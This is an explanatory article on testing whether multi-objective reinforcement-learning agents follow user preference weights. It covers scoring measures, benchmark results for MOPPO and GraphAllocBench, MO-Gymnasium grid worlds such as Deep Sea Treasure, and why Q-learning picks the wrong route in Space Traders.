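$$\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}\rVert}$$

The cosine between the weights and the outcome equals 1 when the two are proportional. *PD-MORL* (2022) uses it to guide training. Its average over the three users is 1.00 for the obedient planner, 0.71 for the careless one and 0.90 for the fixed one. A planner that did the opposite of every request would still get 0.62, because the cosine can't be negative when all the weights and outcomes are positive.

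Spearman's rank correlation takes one objective $d$ at a time. The tester ranks the users by their weight on that objective, ranks the outcomes they received, and correlates the two rankings. If there are no ties, this gives

$$\rho^d = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of weight vectors and $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks for vector $i$. The users' weights on speed rank 3, 2, 1. The careless planner gave them speeds of 2, 10 and 7, which rank 1, 3, 2. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5, and it is the same for safety.

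| Score | Obedient | Careless | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0,0) | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| Sparsity | 34 | 34 | undefined |
| Expected utility, best in set | 7.93 | 7.93 | 8.00 |
| Expected utility, as delivered | 7.93 | 5.53 | 8.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |

The careless planner's correlation of −0.5 is due to chance. There are six ways to match three policies to three users, and the average correlation over all six is 0. One of the six is the correct match, so a planner that ignores its weights would get a perfect correlation one time in six, and a real test needs many more than three weight vectors.

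### Agents that cannot see the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues made a similar comparison between three trained agents. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning method that maximises a single reward. The second agent was MOPPO, Terekhov and Gulcehre's extension of PPO to several objectives from *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. During training, MOPPO receives varying weights as an input, estimates the future return of each objective separately, and combines the estimates using the weights. The third agent was a MOPPO whose network never receives the weights, so it can learn only one compromise for all users.

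Only the full MOPPO can respond to a preference at all. Any score that claims to measure obedience should therefore put it first.

The agents played three games. In Tetris, the three objectives were to clear several lines at once, drop pieces quickly and rotate them. In Snake, 256 snakes shared a grid. Each earned reward for eating food and the corpses of other snakes, and lost reward for dying. The third game was a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which two teams of five gained experience, destroyed enemy towers and tried not to die.

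De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained each method on each game with 30 random seeds and kept the best runs. They then tested MOPPO with 30 weight vectors spaced evenly over the possible weights, and ran 30 batches of episodes for each of the other agents.

| Game and agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA, PPO | 1.330 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| MOBA, MOPPO without weights | 0.345 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
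| MOBA, MOPPO | 0.365 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake, PPO | 1.168 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| Snake, MOPPO without weights | 0.310 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| Snake, MOPPO | 1.021 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris, PPO | 0.127 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| Tetris, MOPPO without weights | 0.118 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| Tetris, MOPPO | 0.428 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

In the MOBA and Snake, plain PPO has the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility. Like the fixed planner above, it plays well enough to satisfy most users without using their preferences. On cosine similarity, MOPPO is slightly ahead in two games and level with PPO in Snake. MOPPO does worse on sparsity in every game because its outcomes are much more spread out than the others'. Sparsity also doesn't measure whether each user gets the outcomes they prefer.

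The rank correlations are more informative. In Tetris, they were 0.874 for clearing lines, 0.733 for fast drops and 0.695 for rotation, so asking for more of something generally produced more of it. In the MOBA, they were 0.737 for experience, 0.520 for avoiding death and 0.056 for towers. A user who cares about towers has almost no influence there. (The paper marks the 0.520 as significant at the 0.001 level. With 30 pairs, the usual test requires about 0.57, so the calculation may have pooled several runs.)

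Snake had the widest range, with 0.959 for avoiding death, −0.160 for food and −0.655 for corpses. The agent follows the first request almost perfectly and does the reverse of the last. It is better to report each objective separately, because the average of the three, 0.05, would suggest that the agent doesn't respond to requests at all.

The comparison includes only the best runs, so it doesn't show how often training produces a controllable agent. Someone who trains a single MOPPO agent could get a less responsive one.

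The experiments ran on PufferMO, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues built by adding vector rewards and weight inputs to PufferLib, a fast reinforcement-learning library. One training run took about 3 minutes for Snake, 4 for the MOBA and 17 for the three billion steps of Tetris. At those speeds, running all 270 one after another would take about a day and a half. By comparison, Chen and colleagues trained each method for three million steps on simulated robots.

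PufferMO can also change the weights during a game. In one Tetris demonstration, the weights switched halfway through from rewarding fast drops and line clearing to rewarding only rotation. After a short lag, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues attribute to the network's memory, the agent rotated its pieces far more often.

### What a negative correlation can mean

In Snake, users who put more weight on corpses got fewer of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward design is the cause. A corpse is worth 0.01, a tenth of the reward for food and a hundredth of the penalty for death. The weights must add up to one, so more weight on corpses leaves less for staying alive, and the snake can't eat any more corpses once it dies. A perfect planner would still stay alive to keep eating, so if this explanation is right, the agent failed to learn to do that from such a small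 reward.

A planner that makes no mistakes can also get a negative rank correlation. Rank correlation is a suitable measure only if the return from an objective should rise with its weight, which need not be true with three or more objectives. Suppose one route scores 5 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for economy, and another scores 4, 10 and 0. For a user with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the first route is worth 7.5 and the second 2.2. For a user with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the first is worth 3 and the second 6.6. The second user puts more weight on speed than the first but should get the slower route, because she also cares much more about safety.

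A tester can avoid this by raising one weight at a time and keeping the others in fixed proportion. The best planner's return on that objective then can't fall, but it may stay flat, which also lowers the rank correlation. If a task has only two sensible behaviours and the best choice switches halfway through the range of weights, a perfect planner gets a rank correlation of about 0.87. MOPPO's 0.874 for clearing lines in Tetris may therefore be close to perfect or well short of it, depending on how many styles of play the game allows.

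Rank correlation also ignores the size of the response. A car that speeds up by 1 cm/s each time its user puts more weight on speed would score 1. A planner that delivered the outcomes (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) to the right users would also score 1, although every user would prefer any of the obedient planner's outcomes to her own. A tester could see this problem from that planner's expected utility as delivered, which would be 2.4, so a tester needs both measures.

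### City budgets and the ordering score

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests preference-conditioned policies in a simulated city. The city has a stock of resources, such as water, food and labour, and a list of demands, such as a food bank, that each need certain resources. At each step the agent picks one demand and adds a unit of production for it, removes one or leaves production unchanged. Adding a unit uses up resources that other demands may need. The objectives are functions of how much the city produces for each demand, and the experimenter can make them smooth, jagged or zero below a threshold.

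The benchmark has 19 problems. The easiest has two demands and two objectives that rise smoothly with production. Others have more demands, up to five objectives, or rewards that appear only after the agent has produced more than a few units. The three largest have 100 demands and 100 resources.

To measure obedience, Jiang and colleagues use an ordering score. They sweep the weight on one objective from 0 to 1, fill in the other weights at random, and run the policy at each step of the sweep. They then compute the Spearman correlation between the order of the weights and the order of the results, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

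$$s = \tfrac12(\rho + 1)$$

The final score is the average over all sweeps and objectives. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, although it could be mistaken for a moderately good result.

On the large problems, Jiang and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with two networks designed for graphs. On the last problem, the better graph network had a hypervolume of 33.7 million, more than four times the ordinary network's 7.9 million. But its ordering score was only 0.54, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.08, while the ordinary network scored 0.82, a correlation of 0.64. The graph network found much better allocations, but they hardly followed the user's preferences.

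A similar split appeared on one of the smaller problems between Pareto Set Learning, an existing method, and a PPO agent that Jiang and colleagues trained. Pareto Set Learning had a slightly higher hypervolume (0.924 of the best possible, against 0.898), but the difference is well within the variation between its five seeds. The PPO agent had a much higher ordering score, 0.916 against 0.647. It was also more reliable by another of their measures, the share of a policy's solutions that are not dominated by any of its other solutions (86% against 27%).

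In GraphAllocBench, Jiang and colleagues run each policy deterministically and leave uncertainty in the environment to future work. The benchmark can therefore show whether a policy responds to preference weights, but not whether the policy handles risk as a user would want.

The same conflict between scores occurs with robots. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to trade off following commands, stability and saving energy. The training normally includes fixed rewards, which the user can't adjust, for a regular gait. Removing these rewards made the robot worse to control. The average rank correlation dropped from 0.741 to 0.638, and the robot fell over about twice as often. But hypervolume rose from 0.693 to 0.906, so someone who selected the design by hypervolume would have chosen this version.

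Bonin and colleagues propose two measures for a policy that has shrunk to a narrow range of behaviour. The first, effective coverage, is the number of distinct trade-offs the policy really offers:

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of preferences for which outcome $k$ is the best available. In the driving example, $C$ is 3 for the obedient planner and 1 for the fixed one. The second measure, abandoned preference mass, is the share of preferences for which the policy achieves less than 90% of a baseline's utility. With the obedient planner as the baseline, the fixed planner's abandoned preference mass is 0, because every user gets at least 95% of the baseline's utility.

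These two results for the fixed planner point in opposite directions, and both are reasonable. In Bonin and colleagues' experiments on training methods, abandoned preference mass tracked losses in performance much more closely than effective coverage did. They acknowledge that this is partly by construction, because abandoned preference mass uses the same outcomes as expected utility.

### Averages and single episodes

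Except for episodic dominance, the scores described so far are calculated from the average outcome for each set of weights. This suits scalarised expected returns (SER), which applies the utility function to the average outcome. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) reports that most of the literature uses SER. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode's outcome and then averages the results, so the tester needs a record of every episode.

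Suppose a driver has to arrive within 30 minutes. One planner always takes 28 minutes. Another takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 100 minutes the tenth time, so its average is also 28. If the tester saves only the averages, the two planners look identical. With a record of each trip, she can see that the second one misses the deadline 10% of the time. She can also apply a different user's utility function later without rerunning the test.

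### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose the driver wants to be on time in at least 88% of trips, and a planner's true rate is 90%. Each trip either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation of a single result is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. The standard error of the measured rate after $n$ trips is $0.3/\sqrt{n}$. For the gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, this must be 0.01:

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 900$$

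Even with 900 episodes, about half of tests will measure a rate below 0.90 and so fail to show the required margin. Running about 2,000 episodes raises the chance of showing that margin to about 84%. Distinguishing two planners with true rates of 0.90 and 0.88 by two standard errors also takes nearly 2,000 episodes per planner.

These numbers are for one weight vector. Testing 30 weight vectors with 900 episodes each takes 27,000 episodes. De las Heras Molins and colleagues averaged results over 2,048 episodes per weight vector in Tetris, 128 in the MOBA and 4 in Snake, although each Snake episode has 256 snakes. With 128 episodes, the standard error of a success rate near 0.9 is 0.027, which is larger than the gap in the example.

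Unlike some other scores, hypervolume and the best-in-set version of expected utility tend to be too high when measurements are noisy, because they depend on the highest results. If a tester measures the same fixed policy 30 times, the highest measurement of any one objective will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of the policies before anyone chooses between them.

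Noise usually weakens rank correlation because it scrambles the order of outcomes that are close together. But it can also make a planner appear to respond to the weights when it ignores them. With 30 weight vectors, the correlation for such a planner will be above 0.36 or below −0.36 about one time in twenty.

Mousa and colleagues measured this more carefully than most. They tested 100 preferences with 1,024 simulated robots each and found an average rank correlation of 0.843. A separate test with only four preferences gave 0.662. For each objective, two of those four preferences assigned the same weight, so even a robot that responded perfectly could score at most 0.95 unless its results for those two also tied. Correlations from tests with different sets of weights are therefore not directly comparable.

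## What can small grid worlds with known best trade-offs show?

A tester can judge a planner more exactly if she knows the best outcome each user could have had. A computer can often work this out for a task with a few dozen states. MO-Gymnasium, the multi-objective library, includes eight small tasks. For four of them (Deep Sea Treasure, Resource Gathering, Fruit Tree and Minecart), it has a function that returns the known Pareto front, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*. The library has no preset preference weights, so the experimenter supplies weights or another utility function for every task.

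| Task | Objectives | Randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure, time | None |
| Resource Gathering | Survival, gold, diamond | 10% chance of death on an enemy square |
| Fishwood | Fish, wood | Whether each turn yields anything |
| Breakable Bottles | Time, deliveries, bottles left on the ground | Drops while carrying two bottles |
| Minecart | Two ores, fuel | Amount of ore per dig (none in the deterministic version) |
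| Water Reservoir | Flooding, water shortage | Starting level, inflow |
| Fruit Tree | Six nutrients | None |
| Four Room | Three types of item | None |

### Deep Sea Treasure

In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine from the top left corner of a grid, one square at a time in any of four directions. The sea floor slopes down to the right and holds ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. According to the Farama Foundation's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, each move earns a time reward of −1, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure and collects its value.

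Vamplew and colleagues published the original treasure values in 2011. MO-Gymnasium offers these as an option, but its default map uses a later set from Yang and colleagues. The treasures are in the same places on both maps:

| Moves needed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (concave) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
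| Default (convex) | 0.7 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 23.7 |

On both maps, all ten treasures are on the Pareto front because getting a better one always takes longer. On a graph of treasure against time, the original values curve below a straight line between the nearest and furthest treasures, while the default values curve above it.

This shape determines which treasures a weighted sum can select. Let $w$ be the weight on treasure and $1-w$ the weight on time. A treasure of value $v$ that takes $t$ moves then scores $wv - (1-w)t$. For three of the original treasures, this gives

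$$\text{value 1: } 2w - 1 \qquad \text{value 16: } 25w - 9 \qquad \text{value 124: } 143w - 19$$

The treasure worth 16 scores higher than the one worth 1 only if $w$ is above 8/23, or about 0.35. It scores higher than the one worth 124 only if $w$ is below 10/118, or about 0.08. No weight meets both conditions. The other treasures in the middle never score highest either, so an experimenter who tries every weight will find only two of the ten. The best choice changes from the nearest treasure to the furthest when $w$ passes about 0.13.

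On the default map, the same three places hold treasures worth 0.7, 16.1 and 23.7. The middle treasure now scores highest of the three when $w$ is between 0.34 and 0.57. With all ten treasures available, it is still the best when $w$ is between 0.50 and 0.53.

A planner that uses weights can therefore do perfectly on the default map and still fail on the original one. On the original map, a user who wants the most valuable treasure within ten moves should get the one worth 16, but no setting of the weights will make the planner choose it.

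The same weights can also represent different preferences in two experiments that use different units. If the experimenter divides the original treasure values by 124 and the times by 19, so that both objectives have a similar range, the jump from the nearest treasure to the furthest moves from a treasure weight of 0.13 to 0.49. A user with a weight of 0.3 on treasure then gets the nearest treasure instead of the furthest.

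### Ways to reach the middle of the front

A planner can get good averages without the middle treasures by choosing at random between the nearest treasure and the furthest. If it goes for the furthest with probability 4/9, it takes 9 moves and collects 55.7 on average, while the treasure that always takes 9 moves is worth only 16. Painter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search*, note that linear weights can reach every point on the Pareto front once policies may be random.

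The random policy is therefore better under SER. But it would give the user with a ten-move limit a treasure worth 1 in most episodes and exceed her limit in the rest, so she should prefer the middle treasure.

A non-linear utility function can select the middle treasure directly. The Chebyshev function measures how far an outcome falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies each gap by its weight, and takes the larger result as the score. The best outcome is the one with the lowest score. With a weight of 0.07 on treasure, the treasure worth 16 scores 7.6, the lowest of the ten, while the treasures worth 1 and 124 score 8.6 and 16.7.

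Like other non-linear utility functions, it rules out the usual step-by-step planning, as Kanazawa and Gupta (2023) point out in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method avoids weights. It trains a network that takes a random input to produce good and varied outcomes for different values of that input. The network can learn concave parts of the front, but the input has no fixed meaning, so the user still has to look at the outcomes and pick one.

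### What changes when a current is added

The standard game is deterministic. The submarine always starts in the same place and every move works, so an agent can collect the treasure worth 124 by memorising nine moves right and ten moves down. Success shows that a planner can find a trade-off and perhaps select it for the right user, but not that it can handle uncertainty. Each move has only one possible outcome, so a planner that considers only the most likely outcome would still get full marks.

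Painter and colleagues built a stochastic version of Deep Sea Treasure to test planning methods. On each move, with probability 0.01, a current carries the submarine in a random direction instead of the one the planner chose. They could vary the number of columns, and treasure values ran from 1 to 1,000.

Painter and colleagues' planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Ordinary tree search stores one average result for each action, which can hide good options when there are several objectives. In one of their examples, the first action leads to (0,4), the second to (4,0), and the third to a further choice between (6,0) and (0,6). If the search has tried both continuations of the third action equally often, its average is (3,3). For a user who cares only about the second objective, the search would then choose the first action, worth 4, although the third can give her 6. Their planner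 instead stores a set of value lists for each action, so it keeps both (6,0) and (0,6).

Each of 100,000 trials drew new weights at random to test how well the search served different users. The score was regret, the gap between the best achievable weighted value for those weights and the value of the policy the search used, summed over all trials. A method that ignores the weights keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. For example, if it always picks (1,0) when the alternative is (0,1), it loses a quarter of a point per trial on average.

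On a map with seven columns, average regret shrank over the trials only for Zooming, the paper's own version, which groups similar weights and divides the groups more finely as it gathers experience. Regret grew steadily for a version based on hypervolume, which did not use the weights. It also grew steadily for a Chebyshev version that did use them, perhaps partly because the test scored it by a weighted sum, which it does not optimise.

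They also compared their search with convex hull value iteration, which calculates the best trade-offs for every state. With a limit of 25,000 updates, the search did better on maps of 40 columns or more. Value iteration converged first on a 30-column map, and it is guaranteed to find the exact answer given enough updates.

These results are good evidence about searching efficiently for different users, but weaker evidence about handling risk. In the standard game, which has no current, all the shortest routes to a treasure are equally good. The current adds a reason for caution, because a submarine that stays close to the sea floor may drift onto a poor treasure and end the episode. It should therefore travel near the surface until it is above its target. But if the four directions are equally likely, the current pushes the submarine down on only one move in 400, so a planner that ignored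 it would rarely do worse.

### Resource Gathering

In Resource Gathering, an agent leaves home to collect gold, a diamond or both. Enemies occupy two squares, and each time the agent enters one, it is killed with probability 0.1, according to the Farama Foundation's *Grid-World* page. The foundation's *Resource-Gathering* page lists three rewards: −1 for death, 1 for bringing home the gold and 1 for bringing home the diamond. An agent that dies on the way back gets no reward for what it was carrying.

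The gold is four squares straight up from home, with an enemy on the last square before it. Going straight there and back takes 8 moves and crosses the enemy square twice, so the agent survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going around the enemy both ways takes 12 moves and carries no risk.

This looks like a choice between speed and safety, but time is not one of the objectives. Without discounting, the longer route is better on survival and on gold, so every user should take it. A conflict appears only if the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards worth less:

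| Route | Gold, γ = 1 | Death, γ = 1 | Gold, γ = 0.9 | Death, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.39 | −0.14 |
| Around | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the straight route brings in more discounted gold. For a user with no interest in the diamond, it is better than going around the enemies when her weight on gold is above about 0.66. Going around on the way out and straight home is a compromise between the two routes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no user has a reason to cross an enemy square, even to collect both resources.

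The discount factor determines whether this experiment tests attitudes to risk at all. At 0.9, the task can reveal when a planner considers only the likeliest outcome. Each crossing is 90% safe, so such a planner would treat it as safe and go straight for the gold, even for a very cautious user. At 0.99, a planner that ignores the weights on gold and survival could still choose the right route to the gold every time.

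### Fishwood

The agent in Fishwood needs fish to eat and wood to cook them. Each turn at the river may yield one fish, and each turn in the woods may yield one piece of wood, with fixed probabilities that the experimenter can set. Episodes last 200 steps, according to the Farama Foundation's page for the task. The library labels it an ESR task because each meal depends on what the agent collected in that episode.

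It tests whether a planner remembers its past rewards. Consider a simplified version with three turns, a success rate of one half in both places, and a meal that needs one fish and one piece of wood. An agent with memory stays in the woods until it has wood, then goes fishing. It gets a meal if it succeeds on at least two of the three turns, which has a probability of 1/2. An agent that fixes its plan in advance does best by spending two turns in one place and one in the other, which gives it a 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 chance of a meal.

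Resource Gathering can't expose this fault because the agent receives no reward until the episode ends. Fishwood's standard episode length also makes the fault hard to see. If each meal still needs one fish and one piece of wood, an agent that spends 100 of its 200 turns in each place gets about 47 meals on average, compared with nearly 50 for an agent that always goes after whatever it has less of. The loss from having no memory falls from a quarter to about 5%. Short episodes are a stronger test because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a long one.

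### Breakable Bottles

Breakable Bottles tests for side effects of haste. The agent must carry two bottles along a five-square corridor. It can carry both at once, but then it may drop one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles* page, the three reward components are a penalty for each time step, a reward for each delivery, and a penalty for bottles left on the ground. The experimenter can set the probability of a drop.

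Suppose an agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three squares between the ends, and that picking up a bottle takes one step. If it drops neither, it delivers both in 6 steps. On 27% of its trips it drops one and has to go back for a replacement, which brings the total to 15 steps. The average is about 8.4 steps, while carrying one bottle at a time always takes 14.

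Both agents eventually deliver two bottles, so the hasty one scores better if only time and deliveries count. A user who cares about the mess has to put enough weight on the third objective, and the tester can check whether the agent then slows down. The same page describes an unbreakable version in which the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. Comparing the two versions shows whether an agent takes more care when a mistake is permanent.

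### Minecart and Water Reservoir

In Minecart, the agent drives from a base to several mines and brings back two types of ore while trying to save fuel. The amount of ore from each dig is random. According to the Farama Foundation's page for the task, the agent observes how full the cart is. A good planner uses this to decide whether to dig again or go home, since always digging a fixed number of times may waste fuel bringing back a half-empty cart.

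A deterministic version has the same map and objectives, but each mine yields a fixed amount. Running a planner on both versions is a simple way to separate problems with trade-offs from problems with chance. If the planner follows the weights in the deterministic version but not in the random one, the randomness is the likely cause.

Water Reservoir is less like a grid world, because both the water level and the amount to release are continuous. The agent runs a dam and by default has to limit upstream flooding and water supply shortages, according to the Farama Foundation's *Water-Reservoir* page. The experimenter can add objectives for limiting hydroelectric shortages and downstream flooding. The agent sees the reservoir's starting level, which is random between 0 and 160, but doesn't know the next inflow when it decides how much water to release.

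A planner that replaces this inflow with its average can make serious mistakes. Suppose the reservoir holds 60 units, users need 50 a day, and flooding starts when the level passes 50. The inflow is normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation 10. For a release of 50 units, the planner predicts a level of exactly 50 the next day, with no flood and no shortage, so it would recommend this release to everyone.

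The level will be above 50 half the time, and the average excess is 4 units. Releasing all 60 units cuts the average excess to 0.8 but raises the next day's average shortage from 4 units to about 11. Over those two days, a user should prefer the larger release if her weight on flooding is above about 0.68. A planner must account for the spread of possible inflows to detect this trade-off.

### Many objectives without noise

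Fruit Tree has six objectives and no randomness. The agent goes left or right at each fork of a tree until it reaches a fruit, which has values for protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals and water. The experimenter can set the tree's depth to 5, 6 or 7, according to the Farama Foundation's *Fruit-Tree* page. At depth 6 there are 64 fruits, and each is the best choice for some set of weights. A tester can find the best fruit for any user by computing 64 weighted sums. Comparing the agent's choices with these answers is a good way to catch a policy that has learned only a few common trade-offs. However, because nothing is random, an agent can reach any fruit by following a memorised list of turns.

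In Four Room, an agent can collect three types of item on its way to a goal. The Farama Foundation's *Four-Room* page lists a reward of 1 for each blue square, green triangle or red circle, and no time penalty. With non-negative weights and no discounting, an agent with enough time should therefore collect everything, whatever the user prefers. As in Resource Gathering, the conflict comes from a factor that isn't one of the objectives. Here, discounting or a tight time limit makes the agent choose which items are worth a detour.

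### Too small, or small enough to solve?

The main objection to these tasks is that they are too easy. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, counted 60 squares that the submarine can reach, so a table of about 240 numbers can store the value of every action in every state. They proposed a version in which the submarine builds up speed and uses fuel, which adds a third objective. A computer with 28 processors took 33 hours to find this version's Pareto front by exhaustive search. The front has 25 useful trade-offs, nine of which can't be found with linear weights. Cassimon and colleagues still called the new version a toy problem, and its moves are as predictable as those of the original.

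A wider survey the next year, *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2022), found little agreement on which tasks to use for testing. Of the 14 papers covered, eight used Deep Sea Treasure, and no other task appeared in more than three. Many other methods had been tested only on the problem their designers wanted to solve. Different papers also used different treasure values in Deep Sea Treasure, so the name alone was not enough to identify a task.

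The survey by Cassimon and colleagues compared tasks by their number of state-action pairs. Deep Sea Treasure has 244, and the image-based Atari game Space Invaders has about 155 million. The researchers acknowledge that this count leaves out how the states change. Adding a random current to Deep Sea Treasure would not make the task harder by this measure, but it would make it a better test of planning under uncertainty.

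Standardisation has improved since then. Alegre, Felten and colleagues (2022) introduced *MO-Gym*, a Python library with shared versions of these tasks, which later became MO-Gymnasium. An earlier collection had not caught on, partly because it was in Java. The shared versions still have options that change the problem, such as the choice of treasure map, so researchers need to report their settings with their results.

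The best reason to use small tasks, despite complaints about their size, is that testers can check a planner's choices against known answers. If a user's weights make the treasure worth 124 the best choice and the planner collects the one worth 74, it has made a mistake, and the tester can calculate exactly how much worse that choice is under those weights. In Tetris, by contrast, nobody knows how closely a perfect player's behaviour would follow the weights. Even known answers need checking. MO-Gymnasium's developers added its Pareto front function in March 2023 and had to correct the calculation for deterministic Minecart that August.

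Randomness makes the best trade-offs much harder to compute exactly. Painter and colleagues could compute them for a seven-column map with a 1% current, but on larger maps they had to compare their results with the best hypervolume in still water. Tests that combine real risk with fully known best trade-offs therefore tend to be tiny, like the four-tile Frozen Lake or Space Traders, in which the planner makes only two decisions for a ship.

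## Why do learning agents choose the wrong route in the Space Traders problem?

Space Traders has only nine deterministic policies, so anyone can list them and pick the best one for a given user. Agents that learn by trial and error usually settle on a different policy, even after 20,000 episodes. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) invented the task in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* to show that a popular family of learning methods can fail when the user's utility is non-linear and the transitions are random.

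### Nine policies and one user

A ship delivers goods from its home planet to a second planet and returns with the payment. The agent picks one of three routes for each leg. The indirect route is slow but always works. The direct route is quicker, but pirates stop the ship 10% of the time. Teleporting is instant but fails 15% of the time. Any failure ends the episode.

| Route | Chance of success | Time out | Time back |
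|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.0 | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.9 | 6 (1 if it fails) | 8 (7 if it fails) |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The first objective is success, with a reward of 1 if the ship gets home and 0 otherwise. The second is time, which counts as a negative reward. If the ship goes out directly and returns indirectly, it gets home 90% of the time. The outward leg takes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 units on average. The return leg adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, because one ship in ten never starts it. The mean outcome is therefore (0.9, −14.5). The mean outcomes of all nine policies are:

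| | Indirect back | Direct back | Teleport back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect out** | (1, −22) | (0.9, −19.9) | (0.85, −12) |
| **Direct out** | (0.9, −14.5) | (0.81, −12.61) | (0.765, −5.5) |
| **Teleport out** | (0.85, −8.5) | (0.765, −6.715) | (0.7225, 0) |

The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. Three policies meet this threshold, and the fastest of them takes the direct route out and the indirect route back.

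Her requirement is about the average over many trips, so the criterion is SER. ESR would not suit her because a single trip either succeeds or fails, so she could meet a threshold of 0.88 on each trip only by succeeding every time. Only taking the indirect route both ways guarantees that.

### Why the agent returns by the wrong route

The agents in these experiments use Q-learning. For each action in each state, the agent keeps an estimate of the total reward still to come, called a Q-value. After each step, it moves the Q-value a little towards what it has just observed, and the learning rate sets how far. In the multi-objective version, each Q-value is a list with one estimate for success and one for time, so the agent also needs a rule for comparing lists.

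For this user the rule is thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO). The agent first adds the rewards it has collected so far, $\mathbf{P}$, to the Q-value of each action:

$$\mathbf{U}(s,a) = \mathbf{P} + \mathbf{Q}(s,a)$$

The agent then caps success values at 0.88, prefers the action with the highest capped value, and breaks ties by time. It therefore chooses the fastest action that meets the threshold, or the action most likely to succeed if none meets it.

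Even with exact estimates, the agent always returns directly from the second planet, whichever route it took there. The Q-values at that planet are (1, −10) for the indirect route, (0.9, −7.9) for the direct one and (0.85, 0) for teleporting. The success reward so far is 0, because the agent receives it only at the end of the trip. Teleporting misses the threshold. The other two routes meet it, and the agent chooses the direct one because it is quicker.

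The agent learns its Q-values for the outward leg on the assumption that it will return directly. The values are (0.9, −19.9) for going out indirectly, (0.81, −12.61) for going directly and (0.765, −6.715) for teleporting. Only the first meets the threshold, so the agent goes out indirectly and returns directly. This policy succeeds as often as the one the user wants but takes 5.4 units longer.

The agent makes its mistake at the second planet, where it treats 0.9 as the success rate of the whole trip. That figure covers only trips that reached the planet and leaves out those that failed on the way there. If the ship travels out directly, one trip in ten fails before arriving, so a direct return lowers the overall success rate to 0.81.

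Remembering past rewards, the usual fix for non-linear utility, doesn't help here. The agent can tell from the elapsed time which route the ship took. But TLO adds the success reward so far to the Q-value, and because that reward is zero on every route, the Q-value stays the same.

Whether a tester notices the fault depends on the threshold she picks. Repeating the steps above for other users, still with exact estimates, gives:

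| Required success rate | Best policy | Policy the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Teleport, teleport | Teleport, teleport |
| 0.75 | Direct, teleport | Direct, teleport |
| 0.80 | Teleport, indirect | Indirect, teleport |
| 0.88 | Direct, indirect | Indirect, direct |
| 0.95 | Indirect, indirect | Indirect, indirect |

The agent chooses the wrong route for every threshold above 0.765 and up to 0.9, and the right route for all other thresholds. A test with only one very cautious user and one very hasty user would miss the problem.

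### Random rewards and random transitions

Random rewards alone do not cause this failure. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, tested a task whose first step gives a reward of 1 or 3 on the first objective, with equal chance, and always leads to the same state. Under SER, the agent should not react to which reward it received, so they had it remember the average of 2 instead. It learned the best deterministic policy in 19 of 20 runs, while the same algorithm found the right policy in only one of 20 runs in Space Traders. In the first task, every episode passes through the second state, so the agent's estimates there cover all episodes.

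Researchers in probabilistic planning had already described the difficulty, as Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge. *Model-Lite Planning* (Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, 2007) gave an example in which a first action costs 1 and leads to one of two situations. In the first, which has a probability of 0.2, the planner can choose an action that costs 50 and is certain to succeed, or one that costs 10 and has an even chance of success. In the second, it can choose an action that costs 30 and has a 75% chance of success, or give up at no cost.

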